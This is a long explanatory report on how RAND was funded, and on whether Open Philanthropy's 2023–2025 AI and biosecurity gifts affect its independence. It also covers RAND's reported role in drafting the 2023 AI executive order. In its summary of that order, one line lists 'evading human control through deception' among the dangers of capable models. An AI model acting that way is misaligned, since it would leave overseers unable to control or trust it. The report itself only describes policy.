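# Philanthropic funding and the independence of RAND's frontier AI research

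## How RAND was funded before 2023, and what independence means for paid research

RAND is an American nonprofit research organization based in Santa Monica, California. It began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces. The federal government has supplied most of its income ever since, in return for studies of military strategy, health care, homeland security and many other subjects.

Starting in 2023, RAND also took tens of millions of dollars for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The funder sees advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, and part of its money has paid for research on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and its risks, security and governance. Critics in Congress and some people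 inside RAND have asked how such a donor affects the independence of an organization that advises governments. Judging that requires knowing how independent RAND was of its earlier funders.

### From Project RAND to a nonprofit

The Army Air Forces created Project RAND (short for "research and development") under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, hoping to keep the civilian scientists of the Second World War working on military problems. According to RAND's *Our History*, the first assignment was to design a "world-circling spaceship" within three weeks, and the May 1946 report described a satellite more than a decade before Sputnik. RAND separated from Douglas in 1948 and became a nonprofit. Its articles of incorporation commit it to charitable, educational and scientific work for the country's welfare and security.

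The Ford Foundation helped with the separation by lending RAND money without interest and guaranteeing a bank loan, which gave the new organization $1 million in operating capital. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, Ford enlarged its loan in 1952, when the nonprofit was four years old, so that RAND could study new subjects, including computers and social problems. Some later accounts describe the loan as a grant.

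The Air Force remained RAND's main customer for a long time, but by the late 1960s RAND had also moved into domestic policy. It opened a joint institute with New York City in 1969, and later put 2,750 families on experimental insurance plans to study how charging patients affects their use of care and their health.

### Contracts, grants and gifts

RAND has three main kinds of income, of which government contracts are the largest. These contracts come from many agencies besides the Pentagon. In a disclosure to Congress, RAND (2022) listed work since fiscal 2019 for the departments of Agriculture, Education, Justice, Treasury and Veterans Affairs, the intelligence agencies, NASA and many others.

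A typical foundation grant to RAND is the $600,000 that the Hewlett Foundation awarded in November 2022, over 24 months, for a standing survey of American school district leaders. Hewlett Foundation's *RAND Corporation* classes the grant as project support. In practice, such a grant is much like a government contract. Both are sponsored research, in which an outside funder pays RAND to study a particular question, usually with a budget and a deadline.

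RAND has more freedom with discretionary gifts, which its president may allocate. RAND says it spends philanthropic support and income from a "modest endowment" on projects too new or too urgent to attract its usual clients. Devex's *RAND Corporation* describes an internal program, Investment in People and Ideas, that used donations and endowment earnings for this purpose. Directed gifts are given for a stated purpose, program or unit. Before 2023 these included $10 million from the family of former defense secretary Frank Carlucci for RAND's graduate school and $2.9 million from the Charles Koch Institute for a RAND center on American grand strategy. The Koch gift funded a dedicated research unit on a sharply disputed question within RAND's national security work, before large language models were a concern at RAND.

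### How an FFRDC study comes about

Much of the government money passes through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organizations run under long-term contracts with government sponsors. RAND runs four. Project AIR FORCE descends directly from Project RAND, the Arroyo Center serves the Army, and the National Defense Research Institute serves the defense secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and others. The fourth, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, serves the Department of Homeland Security. The sponsors give these centers access to sensitive and proprietary data that ordinary contractors do not get. In exchange, the centers accept limits on what work they may do and whom they may compete with.

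Project AIR FORCE chooses its studies on a fixed annual calendar. Each January the Air Force's studies office asks the whole department for topics, then vets and ranks them. A steering group under the vice chiefs of the Air Force and the Space Force approves the plan in June, and the projects begin on October 1. A general or senior civilian official with a question and the money to pay for a study can also approach RAND at any time, according to RAND's *Work with Us*, which is written for prospective customers. The two sides draft a project description, the official accepts RAND's cost estimate, and the studies office approves the package. Either way, each project needs a general or an equivalent civilian as its sponsor, involved "on a continuing basis," according to U.S. Air Force budget papers.

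In September 2021 the Air Force gave RAND a five-year cost-reimbursement contract with a ceiling of $347.4 million, or about $69 million a year. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, records one bid. Congress limits the total defense work that federally funded research and development centers like RAND's may do. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* lists a ceiling of 6,053 staff-years of 1,810 hours each, of which 1,148 go to centers for studies and analysis. RAND's three defense centers share those 1,148 staff-years with two other organizations, and officials usually ask for far more work than the overall ceiling allows. RAND therefore cannot expand this work simply by finding more demand for it, which gives it a lasting reason to seek other funding.

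The sponsor monitors a study while it is under way, and Air Force staff who register on a RAND web portal can read drafts and interim briefings. The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018) is an instruction that binds the whole department. It requires the primary sponsor, the senior official responsible for a center, to approve all work before it goes on contract. The written agreement between the sponsor and the parent organization must describe a process for reviewing work before publication. RAND must send all but the most highly classified results to a central defense library, though depositing them there is not the same as publishing them. Most RAND research is unclassified and free on its website.

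The sponsor also grades the center every year on quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness, and fully reviews it before renewing the agreement, which can run for at most five years at a time. In that review, the sponsor must assess, among other things, whether the center has remained objective and independent. The sponsor therefore judges the independence of researchers whose questions it chose and whose drafts it read.

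The same instruction still lets a center spend set-aside resources on independent research that pursues researchers' own ideas on topics of interest to the department. The sponsor knows about this work but does not direct it.

### Federal rules on objectivity and conflicts of interest

The government's purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, sets out the basic duties in *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. A center must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsors it. The clause does not require a center to tell the public who else pays its parent organization.

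The shortened text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) keeps all of these duties. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* requires the department's contracting officers to use that text from February 1, 2026. It also includes a rule from the early 1990s that bars the department from financing a center if one of the center's trustees also sits on the board of a company with defense contracts, unless the department has approved a conflict-of-interest policy for the trustees.

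The 2018 instruction defines an organizational conflict of interest as a past, present or planned interest that "may diminish its capacity to give impartial, technically sound, objective assistance or advice," or that gives the organization an unfair competitive advantage. The interest may arise through a client, a contract or a financial relationship. Read literally, the definition is broad enough to cover a large donor with a stake in the subject under study. Under the instruction's provisions for individuals, the parent organization should either collect annual statements of financial interests, including any holding above $15,000 in a single company, or screen staff for conflicts task by task.

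The rules also apply to the organization that runs the centers. RAND may work for public bodies and nonprofits outside its FFRDC contracts, while work for profit-making companies normally needs an exception. None of this work may undermine the center's independence, objectivity or credibility "by creating an actual or perceived" conflict. A foundation grant is therefore ordinary and permitted, subject to that test, which the sponsor applies. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the same division that runs the National Defense Research Institute also works for philanthropic foundations, outside the FFRDC.

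These safeguards do much more to protect the sponsor from other people's influence on its researchers than to protect readers of RAND reports from the sponsor's influence. The Air Force contracts with RAND because it has an interest in the answers to its questions, and that interest does not count as a conflict.

### What independence can mean when somebody else pays

RAND states in its list of frequently asked questions that research topics and questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests." A few paragraphs later, it says its research "is guided solely by evidence and data." Both statements can be true if funders influence which questions RAND studies but not what it concludes.

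Agenda influence is a funder's effect on which questions researchers study, who studies them and how much. A sponsor has it by definition. RAND's national security division describes and advertises this influence when it writes that its agenda "aligns with the Department's evolving priorities." Influence on conclusions is a funder's effect on what a study finds or recommends once the question is fixed. People usually mean this second kind when they say that somebody bought a study, and an organization that allows it has little research of value left to sell.

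A sponsor's choice of question can limit what a study concludes. A client who asks only how to carry out a policy well excludes the question of whether to carry it out at all, even though the answer may be honest. Control over method can have a similar effect. For loosely defined research contracts with nonprofits, the long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35* requires a contractor to get the government's approval before changing the phenomenon under study, the objectives or the methodology. The contractor also needs approval to replace the project leader if the government chose the contractor for that person's skills. A federal sponsor thus had formal power over the question, the method and sometimes the person, but not over the findings. Funding can also influence conclusions without any instruction from the sponsor, since a researcher who hopes for a renewal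 can soften a paragraph unasked.

Two further channels deserve separate treatment, because money can pass through them while every individual study stays honest.

One way funding can influence research is through hiring. A grant for a new center pays for staff, who bring views about what is important and what is likely to be true. If a donor funds a field in which most of the available specialists already share its outlook, the research staff may come to share it too, even if no one presses them to change what they write. The effect lasts longer than a single project because the staff go on to propose the next research questions.

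The other is the promotion of findings: which reports get a press release, a briefing on Capitol Hill or a place in congressional testimony, and which are posted on the website without publicity or not released at all. RAND counts testimony and media work among its main activities, and someone has to pay for the time they take.

The evidence for these channels differs. Budgets and publication lists can show influence on the agenda fairly directly. For influence on conclusions, findings that go against the funder's interest are more informative than findings that suit it. A finding that suits the funder proves little, because the evidence may have pointed that way and because funders tend to pick questions whose answers they expect to like.

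### The Army and the Iraq report

In one well-documented case, a government sponsor put pressure on RAND. In the summer of 2005, after 18 months of research, RAND gave the Army "Rebuilding Iraq," a study of the planning for postwar Iraq. RAND produced a secret version and an unclassified one because the researchers hoped that publication would inform public debate before the next war. The study criticized the White House, the Defense Department and other agencies, and the Army kept even the unclassified version from the public.

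Michael Gordon of the *New York Times* uncovered this in February 2008, in a report republished on the History News Network as *Army Buried Study Faulting Iraq Planning*. The Army's explanation, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Today's Must Read*, was that the analysts had in some cases taken "a broader perspective" than the Army wanted. Mother Jones (2008), summarizing Gordon's account, said more bluntly that the Army was afraid of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and the White House. The Las Vegas Sun (2008) pointed out that the Army's own regulations forbid officials to censor or withhold analyses that criticize the service.

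The study was eventually published. Talking Points Memo reported later in 2008 that it was about to come out, and the Center for Public Integrity credits media reports and congressional pressure with making it public.

The Army objected that RAND had answered a larger question than the one it commissioned. To the researchers' credit, the copy that the *Times* obtained still contained the criticisms. But the Army controlled the release, and for roughly three years of a war it kept the study from anyone outside the government. The rule against withholding critical work was in force throughout, but it had no effect until the study leaked and some members of Congress got angry. A study on a duller subject might not have been leaked or angered anyone in Congress.

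### The money before 2023

Before 2023, private donors provided only a small share of RAND's revenue. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*, an August 2020 article, put that revenue at $357 million, with about 83% (roughly $296 million) from federal sources. Philanthropic contributions came to $9.9 million, or 2.8%.

The article also lists $21 million from foundations as roughly 9% of revenue, but that amount is 5.9%. Adding the $9.9 million of contributions brings the total to $30.9 million, or 8.7%, so the article's percentage most likely includes individual donors, while its dollar figure covers only foundations.

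The accounts for fiscal 2022, the last full year before the large AI gifts, are more detailed. The *RAND Corporation* profile on InfluenceWatch, a website about nonprofits and their funders, reproduces the $356.2 million breakdown that RAND published on its site.

| Source of revenue, fiscal 2022 | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary's office and other national security agencies | 62.1 | 17.4% |
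| Health and Human Services and related agencies | 55.7 | 15.6% |
| Homeland Security | 54.3 | 15.2% |
| Air Force | 47.4 | 13.3% |
| Army | 41.8 | 11.7% |
| Other federal agencies | 11.6 | 3.3% |
| **All federal sources** | **272.9** | **76.6%** |
| Private foundations | 18.4 | 5.2% |
| Other nonprofits | 17.1 | 4.8% |
| Philanthropists | 14.2 | 4.0% |
| Foreign governments and international NGOs | 13.6 | 3.8% |
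| Universities | 9.0 | 2.5% |
| State and local governments | 4.7 | 1.3% |
| Companies | 4.1 | 1.2% |
| Other | 2.2 | 0.6% |

An independent figure supports the federal total. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 46557*, a record of the yearly audit required of large recipients of federal money, shows that RAND spent $269.75 million of federal awards that year, within about 1% of the sum in the table. The federal share had fallen from 83% to 77% by then, if both sources define "federal" the same way. Foundations and philanthropists supplied $32.6 million, or 9.2%, close to the corrected figure for 2020.

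RAND's tax return for fiscal 2022 reports $399.1 million of revenue, $43 million more than RAND's own breakdown, in part because it includes $9.5 million of investment income. The share from foundations and philanthropists falls to 8.2% of that larger total. The return also lists $369.4 million in contributions, but most of that must be government money, since foundations and philanthropists gave less than a tenth as much by RAND's own count.

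Individual private contributions to RAND were small. The MacArthur Foundation gave $6.7 million between 1989 and 2014, or about $270,000 a year, according to the 2020 article, and the Carnegie Corporation gave $4.9 million between 2014 and 2019. In 2020 RAND announced a campaign to raise $400 million from donors, more than its annual revenue, and by that August it had $143 million. No foundation in these accounts could have hurt RAND much by withdrawing its funding, but the Air Force, which provided $47.4 million a year, could have.

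### A marijuana study for Vermont

Open Philanthropy's dealings with RAND began in drug policy, with a sum that is small by today's standards. In May 2014 the governor of Vermont signed a law requiring a state official to report on the consequences of legalizing marijuana, but the legislature provided no money for the report. The official found $20,000. Beau Kilmer, co-director of RAND's drug policy center, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. In July, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, agreed to pay the remaining $103,000.

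Open Philanthropy's account of the grant, *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, is unusually open about the reasons for it. Good Ventures had already chosen to explore drug policy reform, and had come to think that how to legalize deserved as much study as whether to legalize. Vermont might act through its legislature, where a careful report could have more influence than in a ballot campaign, and other states could use the report too. The account lists "the potential for influencing the policy in Vermont and beyond" as a reason for the grant.

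The funder's page on the grant also lists its reservations. Vermont might not legalize anything, which would make the report less useful. The law required a report anyway, so the money might only buy a better one, from more experienced and more expensive people. The funder found RAND's rates "fairly high." It also worried about concentrating grants in a small, close-knit circle of researchers, and the way this grant came about supports that concern. Mark Kleiman, a UCLA professor who was already a grantee, told the funder about the opportunity and introduced the funder to Kilmer, his frequent co-author. Kilmer had already asked other foundations without success.

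The funder's influence on the agenda was mild. Vermont's legislature set the question and RAND sought the money, but the funder decided who would answer the question and how thoroughly, which still falls within the definition of agenda influence. The account contains almost no evidence about whether the funder influenced the conclusions. After the report came out in January 2015, the funder looked through some of the press coverage and was "generally pleased with the tenor and content." A funder with a known interest in reform could be pleased with the reception of either an honest study of a sensible reform or a slanted one. RAND staff saw the funder's page in draft, but it was published only after the report, so Vermont's legislators could not have weighed the reasons and reservations on it while the work was going on.

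### The Gates Foundation's teaching program

The Gates Foundation backed the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, a program meant to improve teaching in schools. The program is a better test of whether RAND's conclusions are independent, because the findings were unwelcome.

RAND's study of the program, published in 2018, is more than 500 pages long. According to the 2020 article, it found that the program had failed to improve graduation rates, teacher effectiveness or the retention of the best teachers.

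A large foundation, of the kind that RAND looks to for grants, had its reputation at stake in the study, and RAND published a negative finding. This is stronger evidence than any policy statement on a website that RAND could publish a finding against the interest of a powerful private funder. But the study could draw on graduation rates and records of which teachers stay, which exist whether or not a program's backer likes them. Research on frontier AI in the 2020s had little comparable data. A forecast of how a future model might help someone build a weapon depends far more on the judgment of the people who make it, and therefore on who hired them.

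## The gifts from Open Philanthropy, 2023 to 2025

When Jason Matheny became RAND's president in 2022, Open Philanthropy already knew his work well. It had provided $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University institute that studies AI and other technologies for policymakers. Matheny was CSET's founding director, and before that he had run IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. Between Georgetown and RAND he worked on technology and national security in the White House, and he later served on the trust that helps govern the AI company Anthropic.

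Open Philanthropy said it made its first large gift to RAND, in April 2023, because it was "impressed" with Matheny's work at IARPA, at Georgetown and in the White House, and because it thought RAND was in a good position to use the money.

The funder kept paying for the Georgetown center after Matheny left it. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, the tax return for the year to June 30, 2023, lists $17.9 million for CSET and another $1.2 million for a CSET project on risky biological research. So the funder's interest in the center did not depend on Matheny alone. But CSET had worked on the funder's subjects from the start, whereas RAND worked mostly on other subjects. RAND also had long-standing clients across the government, which a new institute lacks.

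### What the funder wanted from AI policy grants

Open Philanthropy's April 2023 gift to RAND was meant to pay for a program to train people in technology policy and a research fund to give officials the facts they need for "wise decisions" on new technologies and security. Open Philanthropy did not name a policy it favored in either aim. But it classed the gift as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence," and Luke Muehlhauser, the officer who recommended the gift, led its grantmaking on AI governance.

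Open Philanthropy funded advocacy and research at the same time, through different organizations. It listed its July 2024 gift to RAND alongside $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group concerned with AI, and $212,510 for a website that explains AI risk scenarios to policymakers and researchers. A member of its AI governance staff has argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks comes from dozens of people who work for years largely out of public view, on measures such as export controls on chips and AI companies' own safety policies. On that theory, a research organization that officials already trust is very valuable to the funder, probably more so than another campaign group.

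The funder also spent heavily on fellowships and staff placements. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation paid $11.8 million to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government and think tanks. It paid smaller sums for fellowships at the Brookings Institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Federation of American Scientists and several other Washington organizations. RAND's training program is part of the same effort and gives the donor some influence over who is available to do the research.

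### The seven AI gifts

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays many of them. The table lists the gifts to RAND that Open Philanthropy filed under AI risk, with a running total.

| Date | Amount ($m) | Running total ($m) | Stated use | Recommended by | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Technology policy training; research fund on emerging technology and security | Luke Muehlhauser | President's discretion |
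| October 2023 | 10.5 | 16.0 | Training; research fund; Pardee RAND Graduate School; new center for China studies | Luke Muehlhauser | President's discretion |
| April 2024 | 2.5 | 18.5 | Training; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser | President's discretion |
| July 2024 | 5.0 | 23.5 | Several initiatives | — | President's discretion |
| August 2024 | 6.0 | 29.5 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Trevor Levin | President's discretion |
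| May 2025 | 2.5 | 32.0 | Training; research fund; graduate school; China center | Luke Muehlhauser | President's discretion |
| September 2025 | 10.0 | 42.0 | Canary, a project to test AI systems, over three years | Trevor Levin | Directed to Canary |

The funder filed the $42 million under AI risk, but RAND spent some of it on other things. Open Philanthropy's page for the October 2023 gift, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* both list the graduate school and the China center among the uses. Neither page gives the amount for each of the four uses, and both lists begin with "including," so there may have been others. Even the research fund covers "emerging technology and security priorities," a much wider field than frontier AI.

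Only $16 million of the total has a stated use that plainly concerns AI. The August 2024 gift of $6 million went to the Technology and Security Policy Center, one of the two RAND units most concerned with frontier AI, and the other $10 million was for Canary. The amount that reached AI research is between $16 million and $42 million.

Open Philanthropy gave few reasons for these gifts. It had set out at length the reasons for and risks of its grant for RAND's Vermont marijuana study. The October 2023 gift, at $10.5 million, was about a hundred times larger, but Open Philanthropy explained it in four sentences and a list of uses, and expressed no reservations. By 2024 it was describing many of its other grants just as briefly, so RAND was not a special case. Still, outsiders can learn much less about why it chose RAND for the 2023 gift than for the Vermont study.

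### When Good Ventures committed the money

The dates on Open Philanthropy's pages are a poor guide to when RAND received the money. In the year to June 30, 2023, Good Ventures Foundation made four payments to RAND, of $5.5 million, $10.5 million, $10 million and $666,667. The $10.5 million payment matches the amount of the gift that Open Philanthropy dated October 2023. If they are the same gift, RAND had the money at least three months before the published date. That difference would affect any comparison between the timing of the gifts and RAND's work on the October 2023 executive order on AI.

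The four payments came to $26.7 million. RAND had counted only $18.4 million from all private foundations in fiscal 2022.

Good Ventures had also approved $23.8 million for RAND that it had not yet paid, in five sums of $10 million, $7.5 million, $2.5 million, $2.5 million and $1.3 million. By the middle of 2023, it had paid or approved a total of $50.5 million. The only AI gift published by then was the $5.5 million from April.

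Several later gifts look like installments of these commitments. One of the $2.5 million sums matches the April 2024 gift, and the $7.5 million equals the July 2024 and May 2025 gifts combined. The wording also supports this, since the April 2024 page repeats most of the April 2023 page and the May 2025 page repeats the four uses from October 2023. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile that a fundraising company compiles from tax filings, lists payments of $5 million and $2.5 million from Good Ventures in 2024.

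All these sums are round, so some of the matches could be coincidence. But if the matches are right, Good Ventures had approved $26 million of the $32 million in discretionary AI gifts by June 2023, and the "gifts" of April 2024, July 2024 and May 2025 were payments on earlier decisions. This matters for RAND's independence because a donor that has approved three years of payments gives up some of the leverage it would have if it could reward or punish the previous year's reports each year. It can still decline to make a new commitment when the old one runs out.

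Subtracting the $26 million leaves $24.5 million on the return, and a large biosecurity gift probably accounts for about two thirds of that. The August 2024 gift could be part of the remaining $8 million or so. Good Ventures listed the purpose of each sum as "general support," so the return does not show which cause any of them served.

### Biosecurity, forecasting and the total

Open Philanthropy also gave RAND money for two other causes. In August 2024 it gave $3.4 million for a forecasting platform, where participants estimate how likely future events are.

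The biosecurity gift is much larger. Open Philanthropy's page for it listed $14 million in May 2024, while a later record lists $16.5 million. The money was to be spent at Matheny's discretion, and he had designated it for policy and technical research on preventing pandemics and for training people in the field. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, recommended the gift.

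The $2.5 million difference is most likely an extra payment added to the same gift. Good Ventures had approved two sums of $2.5 million for RAND by June 2023, and only one of them fits the April 2024 AI gift. Grantable also lists two payments of $2.5 million in 2024. This can't be proved from the tax records alone because every payment has a general label. Either way, the two figures describe one gift, and adding them together would count most of the money twice.

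With biosecurity at $16.5 million, the totals from 2023 to September 2025 are:

| Cause, as the funder filed it | Total ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from advanced AI | 42.0 | 68% |
| Biosecurity | 16.5 | 27% |
| Forecasting | 3.4 | 5% |
| **All causes** | **61.9** | **100%** |

Using the older biosecurity figure would lower the overall total from $61.9 million to $59.4 million. At least $48.5 million of the $61.9 million, or 78%, was for RAND's president to allocate.

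Open Philanthropy itself sorted the gifts by cause, and the causes overlap. One of the main worries about frontier AI is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a RAND study of that risk could reasonably draw on either fund.

The Canary gift is the most recent known gift to RAND from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving two months later. The funder may have given RAND more since then, or may still do so. It ran an open call for AI governance proposals that closed on January 25, 2026, according to a copy of the notice stored by Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk.

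### How the discretion clause works

Six of the seven AI gifts and the biosecurity gift were "to be spent at the discretion of" RAND's president, or words to that effect. In the list that contains the July 2024 gift, Open Philanthropy wrote that it "gave a gift" to RAND but "recommended" money for every other recipient, nearly always as a grant to support some particular work.

An Open Philanthropy officer recommends a discretionary gift, and Good Ventures pays it to RAND. Good Ventures enters the payment on its tax return as general support, the usual label for money that a charity may spend on any of its work. Matheny allocates the money to programs inside RAND. Open Philanthropy then publishes a page reporting his allocation and files the gift under AI risk or biosecurity, depending on which team's staff recommended it.

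The cause under which Open Philanthropy listed the grant does not bind RAND. Matheny could have moved the April 2023 money to research on schools without breaking any term the funder has published. Open Philanthropy used the cause to describe what it hoped to achieve, but Matheny chose the programs listed on the page.

The order of events is unclear from the pages. Open Philanthropy wrote each one after the allocation, using phrases such as "Matheny has designated this funding." Matheny may have chosen the programs once the money arrived, or he may have described them to Open Philanthropy beforehand and received the money because of them. For the August 2024 gift, Open Philanthropy reported that the whole $6 million had gone to the Technology and Security Policy Center. An officer who worked on AI governance had recommended the gift, so it is hard to believe that the destination surprised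 Open Philanthropy.

### Does discretion protect RAND from the donor?

There is a good case that discretionary gifts help protect RAND's independence. They give the donor none of the powers over question, deadline and method that can come with sponsored research. No researcher owes Open Philanthropy a particular report in return for the $5.5 million. The published terms of these gifts do not give the donor the control over release that the Army had over the Iraq study. Matheny can also use the money for research that no government client would pay for.

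Some of the money went to a graduate school that trains people for every field RAND works in, and to a China center that can study trade or the Chinese military as well as AI. Both would be odd choices if the funder were simply buying AI risk research.

The counterargument is that Open Philanthropy chose who would have discretion over its money. It had paid to launch the previous institute of RAND's president, praised his record as a reason to give, and sent the money to him by name. If it expected him to spend the money much as it would have, it could influence the agenda without attaching conditions or issuing instructions. The clause would protect RAND if the donor and the president disagreed, but there is no public sign that they did.

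Discretion also makes the donor's influence harder to trace. A directed grant has a written purpose that outsiders can compare with the resulting reports. A discretionary gift leaves the decision about how to spend it to RAND's president. A researcher who wants some of the money has to persuade Matheny or the people he has put in charge of it, and may never deal with the donor.

It would be easier to decide between these views if Matheny put a large share of a gift into work far from the funder's concerns, or if the funder kept giving under a RAND president with different priorities. The China center is the closest example of such work, but it is weak evidence because competition with China is central to American debates about AI and chips. Every known discretionary gift came under Matheny, so there is no known example of the funder making one under a different president. The continued payments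 to Georgetown after he left suggest that the funder will support an institution without him, but only one that still works on the funder's subjects.

On balance, the clause makes it hard for a donor to dictate conclusions but does little to prevent influence over the research agenda, since the president can bring the donor's priorities with him.

### Canary, a gift with a purpose

The funder used different terms for Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces the funder's record of the September 2025 gift of $10 million over three years "in support of its work on Canary." The record lists the work as developing better methods of evaluating AI systems, testing systems for dangerous capabilities and sharing the findings with policymakers, and it does not mention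 the president's discretion.

By then Canary had a plan and other backers. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced in October that the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects, had raised about $38 million for Canary. METR expected about $17 million of that. The remaining $21 million or so presumably went to RAND, unless the partners set some aside for shared costs. Open Philanthropy's $10 million may be part of the $38 million or separate from it, so adding the two sums could count it twice.

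The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets the goal that by 2027 any new AI system could undergo rigorous safety evaluations before release. RAND's *Canary* describes the work as risk evaluation and biosecurity research, meant to build the science and tools for understanding emerging risks before companies release new systems.

RAND and METR had published the outlines of this plan almost a year before September 2025, so it did not originate with Open Philanthropy, though the funder's money helped determine its scale. But the plan rests on a view that Open Philanthropy shares, that new AI systems may be dangerous enough to need testing before release. A donor with the opposite view would probably not have funded it.

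The directed gift is in one respect easier to judge than the discretionary ones, because RAND has to produce evaluations and methods, and outsiders can check whether it did. They can also check whether these evaluations ever show that a model is less dangerous than people feared, a result that would fit the gift's stated purpose but give the funder less reason for concern. To judge the discretionary $10.5 million gift of October 2023, outsiders would first have to work out which RAND reports it paid for.

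### Other donors worried about AI

Other funders with similar concerns support RAND's AI work. They include Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI; Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors; Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give away part of their wealth; and Effektiv Spenden, a German charity that collects donations for causes it considers effective.

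Of the four, only Founders Pledge has an amount in Grantable's profile, $1 million in 2024. It gave the purpose as "fund charitable activities," which doesn't show whether the money was for AI work. Grantable uses tax returns filed by American foundations and charities. Individuals such as Tallinn and foreign charities such as Effektiv Spenden don't file these returns, and gifts made on Longview's advice can appear under the donor's name.

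The same profile lists two smaller gifts from 2024. The High Tide Foundation gave $333,334 for Canary. This gift looks like the first third of a $1 million pledge. The Waking Up Foundation gave $250,000 for RAND's research in general.

Good Ventures' $39.3 million in the same filings is far larger than these sums. Grantable calculates that the 39 funders it found gave RAND a total of $50 million between 2020 and 2024, which would make Good Ventures the source of 79%. The true share is lower, because Grantable's profile omits the $600,000 that the Hewlett Foundation awarded in 2022. That award would have placed Hewlett among the six largest funders, so other gifts are probably missing too. But no plausible correction would bring another donor concerned with AI risk close to Good Ventures.

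Two of the smaller donors also had financial ties to the large one. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation paid Effektiv Spenden $777,533 for general support and approved another $1.6 million. It also paid $769,680 for Longview's joint work on AI policy. Nothing suggests that this money went on to RAND, but two of the organizations that might have given RAND a second opinion on what to study were partly funded by Good Ventures.

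## The 2023 executive order on AI and the reported unease among RAND staff

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, about six months after the first of Open Philanthropy's large gifts to RAND. Much of the order dealt with matters such as work visas, civil rights, privacy and fraud. Its fourth section, on safety and security, addressed the risk that very capable models could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, a concern Open Philanthropy shares. Reports that RAND staff had helped draft that section made the gifts a political issue.

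### What the order required

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied mainly on reporting requirements. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control through deception.

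Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to require companies building such models to tell the government about their training plans and the security around them. The companies also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and how those weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a system.

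Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations.

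Two other parts of section 4 matter for RAND's role. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. He also told the White House science office to write a framework encouraging companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Section 4 did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

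President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of this order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

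### RAND's part in the drafting

Most later accounts of RAND's role are based on one article that Brendan Bordelon published in Politico in December 2023. The most official is a letter that Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent to Matheny in September 2024. Cruz opposed the order and had reason to make RAND's role look large.

According to Cruz, Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and some colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. Jeff Alstott, a former White House official, then held that title at RAND. Cruz also wrote that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the work, in Cruz's paraphrase, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

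DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND does research and then shares its "research, analysis and expertise with policymakers." The same article claims that RAND's consulting extended to "drafting the final documents." Cruz, who had good reason to repeat that claim, wrote only of drafts that helped the White House.

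The harshest criticism came from an unnamed AI researcher who spoke to Politico. According to the website Liberty Nation, the researcher said that RAND had gone beyond a "technical assistance operation" to become an "influence operation." The researcher objected that RAND had been the "initial recommender" of key provisions, when it should have helped officials carry out their own priorities.

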